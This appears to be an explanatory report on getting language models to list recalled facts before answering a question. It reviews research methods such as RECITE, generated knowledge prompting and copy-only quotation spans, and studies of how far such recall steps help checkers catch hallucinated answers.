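# Asking a language model to recall facts before it answers, as a way to expose hallucinations

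## What a recall step is and what it can reveal

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text it is given. People use these models to answer factual questions, and the models often answer from memory, without consulting any source. A *recall step* is text that a model produces before its final answer, containing factual statements meant to be relevant to the question. A *recalled fact* is any factual statement in that text that was not already in the question. A person or a program can check recalled facts one at a time. If one is false, the reader has a reason to distrust the final answer that they would not have had from seeing the answer alone.

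Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, trained BART, a small language model, to write out a memorised passage and then the answer. When asked for the common abbreviation of Southern California, BART answered "Southern California" if it replied directly, but "SoCal" if it wrote the passage first. They mentioned better interpretability as a side benefit. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, got larger models to do the same by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash often writes down related facts without being asked when its reasoning mode is on.

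### Answering from memory

The name *closed-book question answering* comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who compared the model to a student taking an exam without books in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. The model has no search tool or supplied documents, so it can draw only on its *parametric knowledge*, the information that training has stored in its weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. The three researchers already saw a drawback in this. A system that looks things up usually gives some indication of what it consulted, but their model spread its knowledge over about 11 billion weights "in an inexplicable way" and produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

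Models remember far more now than they used to, but they still have gaps. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, the best accuracy in November 2026 was 68%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Models also differ in what they do when they lack the answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, which does not mean that 96% of its answers were right.

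A bare answer gives a reader little to check. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to give just the day and month, and only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who had asked once would have had only "03-07" to examine.

### False claims and unsupported claims

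Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, though they note that another common definition is text with no grounding in the training data. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it, even when it happens to be true. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a claim is correct from whether the evidence supplied for the task supports it.

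This report uses both tests to define a *hallucination* as a statement presented as fact that is false or, where someone supplied a source, that the source does not support. For example, if a tenant gives a model a lease and asks what it says about notice periods, a correct statement about the general law of notice is a hallucination if the model wrongly presents it as a term of the lease. In closed-book answering there is no source, so the only test is whether the claim is true.

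That test can be inconclusive. Yu and colleagues point out that a claim may still be true when a checker searches the open world and finds no source for it, and they label such cases "unknown". In this report, an *unsupported claim* is one for which the checker found no adequate evidence. "Lord Salisbury never climbed the Eiffel Tower" might well be unsupported, since few people would have written down whether he did. The lack of a source would not justify marking it false.

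### One question, answered twice

In an invented example, a person asks a model who was British prime minister when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers William Gladstone.

The person starts again and asks for the relevant facts first. This time the model writes:

1. The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1889.
2. Lord Salisbury became prime minister for the second time in 1886.
3. William Gladstone replaced Salisbury in 1888.

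Then it gives the same answer, William Gladstone. The first two facts are true, but the third is false because Gladstone did not return to office until 1892. The right answer is Salisbury.

The first reply gives a checker a single claim. The checker can look it up and find it wrong, but cannot tell why. The model may have misdated the tower, muddled the order of governments, or picked a famous Victorian. The second reply gives the checker three more claims to inspect, and the last one is wrong. If the date is changed from 1888 to 1892, the other two facts lead to Salisbury. Yu and colleagues point out more generally that the same wrong answer can come from an unsupported premise or a bad inference, that each needs a different repair, and that a judge who sees only the final answer cannot recover evidence the model never displayed.

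The gain is modest on a question this easy, since looking up the prime minister of 1889 takes no longer than checking the third fact. A recall step is more useful when the answer is hard to look up but the facts around it are easy to check. It also helps a reader who knows part of the subject. Someone who remembers that Gladstone returned to office in 1892 will question the third fact, but might have accepted his name alone.

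The false line does not prove that the model lacks the true fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that state something wrongly in the middle of a chain of reasoning but get it right when asked about it separately. Nor does the false line prove that the third line produced the answer. The text a model displays is itself generated, and the model may have settled on Gladstone for some other reason. A *faithful trace* is one whose stated content is what actually led the model to its answer, and checking the facts does not establish that.

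### Four possible outcomes

A *reasoning trace* is all the text a model writes between the question and the final answer; a recall step may be all or part of it. Gekhman and colleagues call a trace *clean* if all its recalled facts are true and *hallucinated* if at least one is false. Either kind can precede a right or wrong answer, and the invented example can illustrate all four combinations.

| Recalled facts | Answer | Invented example | Position of a reader who sees only the answer |
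|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Right | Tower 1889, Salisbury from 1886, Gladstone from 1892; answer "Salisbury" | Has a true answer and no grounds for it |
| All true | Wrong | The same three facts; answer "Gladstone" | Misled, and a check of the facts would have raised no alarm |
| At least one false | Right | Tower 1887, other facts true; answer "Salisbury" | Has a true answer and does not know that an error came before it |
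| At least one false | Wrong | Gladstone from 1888; answer "Gladstone" | Misled, and a check of the facts would have given a warning |

A wrong answer is more dangerous when it follows true facts, because a reader who checks the facts may become more confident in the answer. In the prime minister example, a careful reader could still catch the mistake by redoing the last step, since 1889 falls between 1886 and 1892. Many factual questions have no such step. A model could correctly list a scholar's university, field and best-known papers and then give the wrong birthday, and nothing in the list would contradict it.

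A false fact followed by a right answer is harder to judge. In the table, the model recalls the wrong year, 1887, but still gets the right answer because Salisbury was in office that year too. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, illustrate another way this can happen. A model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, takes both claims back, and correctly answers "Mount Everest". Rejecting every answer that follows a false fact would discard these correct answers. The name alone is enough for a quiz, but a student who copies the supporting facts into an essay copies the error as well. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, annotators recorded "no hallucination" for replies whose main point was right but whose added details were false, and wrote down the false passage separately.

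Many readers can see only the answer. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of withholding the raw reasoning and offering summaries on request. A summary may leave out the fact that the model got wrong. The simplest way around this is to ask for the relevant facts in the reply itself, although Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning there.

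### How it differs from reasoning, search and later checking

Step-by-step reasoning, often called chain-of-thought, derives something new from text the model already has. Atmakuru and Goyal give the example of a model that miscounts the letter r in "raspberry", notices, and re-reads the word in the question. A model that gives the wrong location for Mount Everest has no such text to re-read and can rely only on its memory. In practice, recall and reasoning mix. Sun and colleagues imagine a student who has to name the tenth decimal of π. The student has never read a sentence that states it, but can recite 3.14159 26535, which is recall, and count along to the 5, which is reasoning.

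For plain factual questions, recall makes up much of the reasoning trace. Gekhman and colleagues found that the model rarely derived answers logically and mostly listed candidate answers, recalled related facts, or described searches it couldn't run. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it went through the kings in order and arrived at Birendra.

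Searching outside documents brings in text that someone else wrote, which a reader can open and compare with the answer. A recalled passage may look just like an encyclopedia entry, but it comes from the same weights as the answer, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is correct. When a good document is available, it usually improves accuracy more than recall does. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that every version it tested of nanochat, a family of small models, became much more accurate when given a passage containing the answer. Search can also help check recalled facts. Gekhman and colleagues had the model answer from memory, then used a separate program with web access, the *verifier*, to judge each recalled fact.

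To check an answer after it is written, a person or program splits it into claims and looks them up, or asks the model to review or justify it. Facts that a model writes before answering can improve or worsen the answer, whereas facts it writes afterwards cannot have influenced it and may simply fit the conclusion. Yu and colleagues note that a model reviewing its own work can also repeat the false premise it began with. The two methods are easy to combine, since a recall step gives a later check more statements to examine.

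### The question, and a word with two meanings

In this report, "recall" always means remembering. In statistics, it is the share of the cases a test should catch that it does catch. Roberts and colleagues use the statistical sense when they report "a recall of 36.2" for one of their models, in a paper about what models remember. This report calls that statistic the *detection rate*, the share of wrong answers that a warning signal catches. The *false alarm rate* is the share of right answers that the signal flags.

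The central question is whether the accuracy of the recalled facts indicates that an answer is hallucinated. *Recall accuracy* is the share of checkable recalled facts that are true, which is two out of three in the list about the prime ministers. Gekhman and colleagues found that traces with false facts end in wrong answers more often than traces without them, even for the same question. But they did not insert the false facts themselves, so, as Yu and colleagues caution, low confidence or some other property of the trace could cause both errors. False facts can still serve as a warning sign, because this only requires that they tend to occur with wrong answers.

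The signal is more useful when false recalled facts are more strongly associated with wrong answers. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A false recalled fact precedes 30 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. The detection rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Two-thirds of the answers that follow a false fact are wrong, compared with 10 of the 55 that follow only true facts.

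## How a model is made to state facts first

A user can make a model recall facts first by telling it to list the relevant ones before it answers. Researchers have built more elaborate procedures on that idea, usually to make the answers more accurate. The procedures also differ in how much work they leave for a checker. One produces a single short statement and another produces 20 passages, and some mix the recalled facts with reasoning.

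### Short statements, tried one at a time

*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers commonsense questions with a fixed set of possible answers. In one of its benchmarks, NumerSense, the model fills in a missing number, as in "penguins have ___ wings". The procedure has two stages, and a different model can handle each.

In the first stage, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, received a prompt containing an instruction, five worked examples and the new question. Each example paired a question with a helpful statement written by a person. For the penguin question, the statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." The researchers avoided "Penguins have two wings" because they wanted statements that lead towards the answer without giving it. GPT-3 continued the prompt 20 times with some randomness, and a program removed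 blanks and repeats, leaving up to 20 statements.

In the second stage, another model scores the possible answers to the question up to 21 times, once with the question alone and once with each statement placed in front of it. Each time, it gives every possible answer a probability. The program then picks the answer that received the highest probability in any of the runs. If q is the question, k₁ to k₂₀ are the statements and k₀ is blank, the program chooses the answer a with the largest value of

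max p(a | kₘ, q), taken over m = 0, 1, …, 20.

One NumerSense item reads "the word children means ___ or more kids". Given only the question, the model assigned a probability of 0.37 to "one" and 0.35 to the correct answer, "two". Adding "The word child means one kid" before the question raised the probability of "two" to 0.91, so the model answered correctly.

This rule helps a checker because, unless the version with no statement won, there is exactly one winning statement, and it was certainly in the model's input when the model produced the winning score. But the rule selects the most confident answer without testing whether the statement is true. A false statement that strongly supports one answer can beat a true statement that weakly supports another, and human raters did find false statements among the winners. Commonsense statements can also be hard to verify. A checker can look up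 whether the lowest score wins at golf, but "People who help others are usually happier", another winning statement, is so vague that two careful checkers could disagree about it.

The statements helped most when the answering model had no training on the task. Google's T5-11b improved from 64.05% to 72.47% accuracy on NumerSense and from 44.89% to 55.00% on QASC, a set of school science questions. Accuracy on QASC stopped improving at about 20 statements and fell when Liu and colleagues added more. The model that wrote the statements also had to be large. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, added 10.5 points on NumerSense, a version with 6.7 billion added 5.0, and the two smallest gave no significant gain.

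The procedure needs a list of possible answers to score. A question such as "When was Adam Kalai born?" does not come with one.

### A recited passage and a vote

Sun and colleagues designed their method, RECITE, for factual questions with open-ended answers. Where GPT-3 wrote a sentence or two, their models write a passage in the style of an encyclopedia. The basic version works like this:

1. The prompt contains a few example questions, each followed by a passage that bears on the answer, and then the new question.
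2. The model continues the pattern by writing a passage for the new question from memory.
3. A program puts that passage at the front of a second prompt, which contains example questions with short answers, and the model answers the new question.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 20 passages and 20 answers, and the most common answer wins.

For Natural Questions, a benchmark of queries that people typed into Google, the researchers took the example passages from Wikipedia text that the benchmark's annotators had marked. They wrote the passages for two other benchmarks themselves, and some are inaccurate. In the prompt for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, two of the four pairs of example passages contradict the example answers. One pair dates *Arthur* magazine to 2002 and *First for Women* to 1989, but the example answer gives the older of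 the two as *Arthur's Magazine*, a different publication that dates from 1844.

The method uses a vote because a single passage often fails to answer the question. The researchers asked UL2, a Google model, when daylight saving time began in the United States. It produced one passage about Britain, two that only explained the practice and one that gave the year 1918. A fact may also appear in several places in the training text, so different passages can lead to the same right answer.

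For HotpotQA, the model writes two passages in a row and can use the first when writing the second. One question was where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. In one sample, the model named the director, Adriana Trigiani, in the first passage and correctly placed her in Greenwich Village in the second. In another, the model wrote about Trigiani first and the film second, never mentioned where she lived, and answered "New York City".

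When the model samples with little randomness, the 20 passages come out much alike, but more randomness leads to more factual mistakes. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem with *passage hints*, addresses within Wikipedia such as "Child support — Compliance and enforcement issues — Enforcement — Paragraph #2". The model generates a varied set of hints, a program removes duplicates, and the model writes the most probable passage for each remaining hint. It then reads all the passages together before answering. Models do not learn this addressing scheme from a few examples, so the researchers trained PaLM, another Google model, for about a day on artificial questions paired with hints and passages.

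The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that the 62-billion-weight PaLM answered with an exact match to a reference answer.

| Method | 5 examples in the prompt | 64 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25.76 | 28.98 |
| Recitation, 20 samples and a vote | 28.70 | 31.34 |
| Varied recitation with passage hints | 32.20 | 33.23 |

These figures are out of date. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% on Natural Questions without a recitation prompt, although they graded answers slightly more leniently. The gains in the table also have more than one possible cause. Recitation had 20 attempts and the direct method had one, so some of the first gain may come from voting. The version with hints had extra training on Wikipedia pages that Google had returned for the benchmark's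 queries, which may have reinforced the model's memory of the facts. The HotpotQA comparison is fairer because ordinary step-by-step reasoning also got 20 samples and a vote. On that benchmark, PaLM scored 20.51% with direct answers, 23.73% with step-by-step reasoning and 26.46% with recitation.

Reciting a passage helped less than being given the right one. On a portion of Natural Questions, Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 35.84% with its own recitations, 49.32% with the passage that annotators had marked, and 33.20% with the top result from BM25, a standard keyword search. UL2, a weaker model, scored higher with the search result than with its own recitations.

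RECITE produces a lot of text for a checker to review. Twenty passages with five claims each would make 100 claims, many of them irrelevant to the answer. One of UL2's passages describes Heisenberg's uncertainty principle correctly but dates it to 1935 instead of 1927 and gives Heisenberg an assistant called "Walther von Braun". The checker has to decide whether such mistakes matter when the question is only whose principle it is.

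Comparing several passages reveals some errors without any research. When asked whether the bands Local H and For Against both come from the United States, UL2 placed Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago in four different samples. At least three of those locations must be wrong, though all four support the correct answer, yes.

### Separate markers for memory and reasoning

Many answers mix remembered facts with inferences from them. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained models to label the two as they write. They added special tokens to the vocabulary, one kind to mark the start of a memory step and another to mark the start of a reasoning step. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit, and a special token is one that does not occur in ordinary text.

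To make the training examples, the researchers gave GPT-4o a question and its correct answer and asked for a plan with a label on every step. Wherever a step needed a fact, GPT-4o wrote a factual question, such as "What were the Roman Colosseum games?" A second copy of GPT-4o answered these questions, and a program inserted the answers into the plan. The researchers then trained smaller models on the results. Given a new question, a trained model produces labelled steps and an answer, and a simple program can extract every memory step.

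Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 78.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps, compared with 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. To test whether the markers themselves helped, Jin and colleagues also trained models with the two kinds of marker shuffled. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 79.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 73.4% to 66.8% for the older LLaMA-2-7B. Correct markers therefore helped both models, but the newer one lost less accuracy without them.

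The labels are only partly reliable. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, classified 89% to 94% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's memory steps as containing factual knowledge, depending on the benchmark, but only 71% to 78% of its reasoning steps as reasoning. Someone who checks only the memory steps can therefore miss factual claims in the reasoning steps. This problem appears even in a training example that the researchers display, about whether mixed martial arts comes entirely from the games at the Colosseum. The three memory steps describe the sport and the games. The last reasoning step adds that both "involve unarmed combat", although gladiators typically fought with weapons.

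Jin and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort LLaMA-3.1-8B's wrong answers by cause. It classified 1.7% of the errors on StrategyQA and about 21% on each of the other two benchmarks as memory errors, and the rest as reasoning errors. If that is right, even a perfect check of the memory steps would explain few of the mistakes on these tests. But the figures depend on one model's classifications, and the benchmarks tend to test common knowledge and tricky inferences, so the split would probably be different for questions about obscure birthdays.

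### Exact quotation from a supplied document

A model can misquote a document even when the document is in its prompt. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long list of numbered entries and asked for the value of one of them. On short and medium-length lists, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 80.6% of the time when the question named the entry, but only 27.1% of the time when the model first had to solve a maths problem to find out which entry it needed. The main problem was copying the entry. Even after the researchers inserted the correct number and the exact start of the entry into the model's output, it completed the entry correctly only 40.7% of the time.

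Their remedy is a *recall span*, a stretch of output between two special tokens in which the model can only copy. "Recall" here means fetching text from the supplied material, so this is no longer closed-book answering. The model decides when to open and close a span, and a program restricts its choice of every token in between.

Let c be the searchable text, and let r₁ … rₖ be the tokens the model has copied so far in the current span. The program permits a next token v only if the sequence r₁ … rₖ v occurs somewhere in c, except that it always permits the token that closes the span. A model normally chooses its next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary and turning the scores into probabilities. The program sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

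Suppose the lease from the previous section contains two sentences: "The tenant must give two months' notice. The landlord must give three months' notice." Suppose also, for simplicity, that each word is one token. If the model opens a span and copies "The tenant must give", the only word it can add is "two". It cannot write "one" or "three", even if it assigns them a high probability, because neither word follows that phrase in the lease. Every permitted word extends an existing match, so the finished span must appear word for word in the searchable text and cannot be an invented quotation.

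The model can still choose the wrong sentence to quote. If a tenant asks how much notice to give, the program will let the model copy "The landlord must give three months' notice", which is an exact quotation but does not answer the question. The model can also cut a sentence short, because it may close a span at any point. From "The tenant may sublet only with the landlord's written consent", it could quote just "The tenant may sublet". Because the rule does not apply outside the span, the model can also quote the right sentence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

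A less obvious gap is that the searchable text includes the model's own earlier output as well as the prompt. If the model has written "the notice period is one month" while reasoning, it can later copy that sentence in a recall span, where it will look just like a quotation from the lease. A checker can prevent this by searching only the lease for the quoted words.

Whitecross and Rahimi had to teach their models when quoting is useful. GPT-5.2 rewrote 1,795 reasoning traces so that mentions of a document became quotations. One trace had reported that a document calls Marc Forster a German-born filmmaker, and the new version quotes the document's sentence instead. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score depended on the answer, the format and how much the quotations overlapped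 with passages known to contain the evidence. At first the models opened 20 to 40 quotation spans per reply, but they settled at five to seven and chose more relevant passages.

Requiring exact copying helps with some tasks and hinders others. The researchers trained a version of their Qwen2.5-7B model without this restriction. Its accuracy on the task that combines a maths problem with a lookup was 72.1%, compared with 92.8% for the restricted model. But the unrestricted model did better on questions that require one supporting passage (69.5% against 63.4%) and on questions that require several. The restriction may hinder the model when a paraphrase would work just as well.

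### Quoting from memory

A program can also compare closed-book answers with a collection of trusted text. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to repeat passages from their training data word for word, and built a fast test for whether a string occurs in a trusted collection. After this training, the models produced up to 130% more verbatim quotation. The training doesn't force models to quote, so some of the output will still have no match in the collection.

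*RING* (2026) describes a model that learns to reproduce relevant "memory units" (known pieces of text) from its weights before it answers. Part of its training reward depends on how closely the reproduced text matches the correct unit, judged by exact matching rather than by meaning. Its recitations are much easier to test than RECITE's because they can be compared with an original. *SSRL* (2025) describes a looser arrangement in which a model acts as its own search engine, generating the information that a real search would have returned.

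### Models that recall without being asked

Many current models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash, recall facts without being made to. These facts are harder to collect, though, because they are mixed with plans, guesses and repetitions of the question. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to extract a list of facts from each trace and delete any that restated the question. For an experiment on whether the facts help, they also deleted statements that gave away the answer. They could not delete every sentence that contained the answer, because a model may mention a name in passing, such as one king in a list, before giving it as the answer.

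Reasoning models do not necessarily recall facts as well as they can. Ma and Hewitt found that adding the words "think step-by-step" to a prompt raised scores on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across four models. GPT-5.2's score rose from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions. The same words made three of the four models slightly worse at mathematics.

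A model that gets better at recall does not always state more facts for a user to check. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with a reward for correct trivia answers, and its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its average reasoning trace grew only from 94 tokens to 107, still less than 100 words. In many of the cases where training corrected a wrong answer, the model reached the answer sooner. Users who want facts to check are better off asking for them than relying on a more accurate model to list them.

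### Which designs are easiest to check

A checker has to do two things: find the recalled facts and test them. Few of the designs make both easy.

| Design | Finding what the model recalled | Testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated knowledge prompting | Very easy: a program stores each statement separately and knows which one won | Often hard, because many commonsense statements have no clear source |
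| Recitation with a vote | The passages are easy to find, but someone must split up to 20 of them into claims | Look up each claim; contradictions between passages reveal some errors at no cost |
| Memory and reasoning markers | A program can extract the memory steps, but will miss facts in reasoning steps | Look up each claim |
| Quotation from a supplied document | Very easy: markers surround each quotation | Search the document for the exact words, then judge whether they are relevant and complete |
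| Unprompted reasoning | A person or another model must extract the facts | Look up each claim |

Exact quotations are the easiest to check, but the check shows only that the document contains the words. If a lease has a misprint, the model will copy it. For closed-book questions, where the model has no document to quote, the most convenient method is adapted from generated knowledge prompting. The model writes a few short statements, one claim per line, before it answers. The checker must still look up each claim. If the model reads the whole list before answering, there is also no record of which statement it relied on, as there would be if a program scored the statements one at a time.

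## Why writing facts down first changes the answer

Listing facts before answering a closed-book question can improve a model's answer, mainly because models often fail to produce facts that they have stored. The model has no new source, and its weights don't change when it writes the list.

### Stored facts that a model fails to produce

A model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The wrong answer alone does not show whether the fact is missing from the weights or the model failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these two cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

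One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model *encodes* this fact, or contains it in its weights, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the sentence. In a second version, they followed the same opening with a question about the bassist. They turned off reasoning in both versions so that the model could not work out the name from other facts.

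To test whether the model could recall the fact without the article, they asked it four questions. The answer to two of them, worded differently, was the bassist, and the answer to the other two was the band that Paterson helped to form.

The model answered every question eight times. If c of its answers were correct and i were incorrect, its score was

g = c / (c + i),

which leaves out partial answers and refusals. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if g was above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known if g was above 0.5 on all four questions. They asked the four questions with reasoning off and again with reasoning on, then sorted the facts into five profiles.

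| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | With reasoning off | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning on | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning on | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

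The Gemini-3 models and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. With reasoning off, Gemini-3-Pro encoded but failed to recall 25.8% of the facts, and GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 33.7%. Turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. The questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve an answer it has already stored.

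The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it must pass all four tests to count as knowing it. If it always names the bassist and never names the band, the fact is encoded but not known. In larger models, 40–50% of the "recall failures" with reasoning off were facts that the model failed to recall only when the question reversed the order in which the article gives the two names. The model usually has some link in that direction too, since the models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better, when they could choose from four possible answers.

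Obscure facts were also hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the popular pages and 20.1 for the obscure ones. A recall step may therefore help most with obscure subjects, where a checker may also have the fewest sources to consult. The figures probably overstate how much models store about subjects outside Wikipedia, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text.

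Telling a model to reason may not have the same effect as training it to. With reasoning on, the models trained to reason gave the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. Most of the Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, became more likely to get at least one attempt right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Beyond Reasoning* that a prompt to think step by step helped three small open models inconsistently, even though the models often produced the right answer at least once in many samples. Someone who tells a small model to list facts first may not get the gains that Gemini-3-Pro or GPT-5 gets from reasoning.

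### Supplying the first piece of the answer

A person with a name on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing the first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a similar cue on 16 open models. They started each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They excluded single-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer.

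On three sets of English questions, this one token corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's wrong answers. The largest models made fewer mistakes, but the token still corrected 40–50% of those. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong first token lowered it in two Llama models.

But a correct cue also narrows the choices. If someone asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and supplies the letter "P", a model could guess Paris without having stored the fact. To test whether the cue did more than this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They gave the model each question with the first token of its correct answer, then with the first token of its partner's answer, and compared how confidently the model continued. They chose pairs in which the model had rated both tokens unlikely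 and about equally probable. If the cue only narrowed the choices, the model should have been equally confident after either token. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

That is evidence of stored knowledge, but the difference is modest. Some of the corrected answers were probably good guesses, so the 22–49% range likely overstates how many errors happened because the model had stored the answer but started its response badly.

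The cue and reasoning tend to fix the same mistakes. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B reason through each question 16 times without a cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat a single right answer as a sign that the model encodes the fact. This test is looser than the one Calderon and colleagues used, because it allows reasoning and gives the model 16 chances to guess.

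Cueing cannot help an ordinary user, who does not know how the answer starts. The researchers tried to get around this by starting the reply with each of the 36 letters and digits and keeping the answer that Llama-3.1-8B gave the highest probability. Accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, although at least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of the questions. The model usually gave its own wrong start a higher probability than the right one. A recall step instead changes the text before the first token of the answer, which can make the right start more probable without anyone supplying it.

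### Measuring what reasoning can reach

Gekhman and colleagues studied which features of that earlier text matter. They used models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, so each comparison kept the weights the same. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

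Their main measure was *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Suppose, for example, that a model gets a question right in 3 of 100 attempts. Its pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 3%. Its pass@10 is about 27%, and its pass@100 is 100%.

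Pass@k at large k indicates whether a model can reach a correct answer at all, even if it rarely does. With up to 100 samples per question, reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The advantage often grew with k, and reasoning sometimes nearly doubled the score, as it did for the open model Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the scores with and without it should have converged as k grew.

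The measure relies on a grader who knows the right answer to find it among the samples, which a user cannot do. Many attempts also make lucky guesses more likely, especially when the answer is a year. To reduce lucky guesses in EntityQuestions, the researchers chose templates with many possible answers.

The gain does not seem to come from breaking complicated questions into parts. SimpleQA-Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as needing only one step, and reasoning did not help measurably more on the questions labelled as complex. But there were few complex questions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

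### Meaningless filler

The first explanation that Gekhman and colleagues tested is that writing extra text before answering gives a model more computation, whatever the text is about. They call this a *computational buffer*. A model puts each token through a fixed number of layers of calculation. If it answers immediately, it can use only the calculations it made on the prompt. Each extra token adds another round, which can build on the results of earlier rounds.

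To test this, researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler in its context, the model's accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

The model might work better in reasoning mode, perhaps because it saw more examples of that mode in training. To test this, the researchers kept reasoning on but replaced the trace with a single "Let me think." The full-length filler did consistently better than this short version, so the extra length helped. The 5.6-point gain on SimpleQA-Verified could still include some benefit from the mode itself.

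One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning on, it correctly answered 2018, although in its trace it only repeated the question and planned a search it could not run. It also answered 2018 after the full-length filler, but got the year wrong after a single "Let me think." A model can easily confuse two neighbouring years by chance, so this example illustrates the effect without proving it.

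More filler was not always better. To compare lengths, the researchers combined the gains at every k from 1 to 100 into one score:

Ω = Σ k·dₖ / Σ k,

where dₖ is the percentage by which a method improves pass@k over reasoning off. The gain at k = 100 therefore counts 100 times as much as the gain at k = 1. On SimpleQA-Verified, the score rose as the input grew to 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. At no length did filler do as well as real reasoning.

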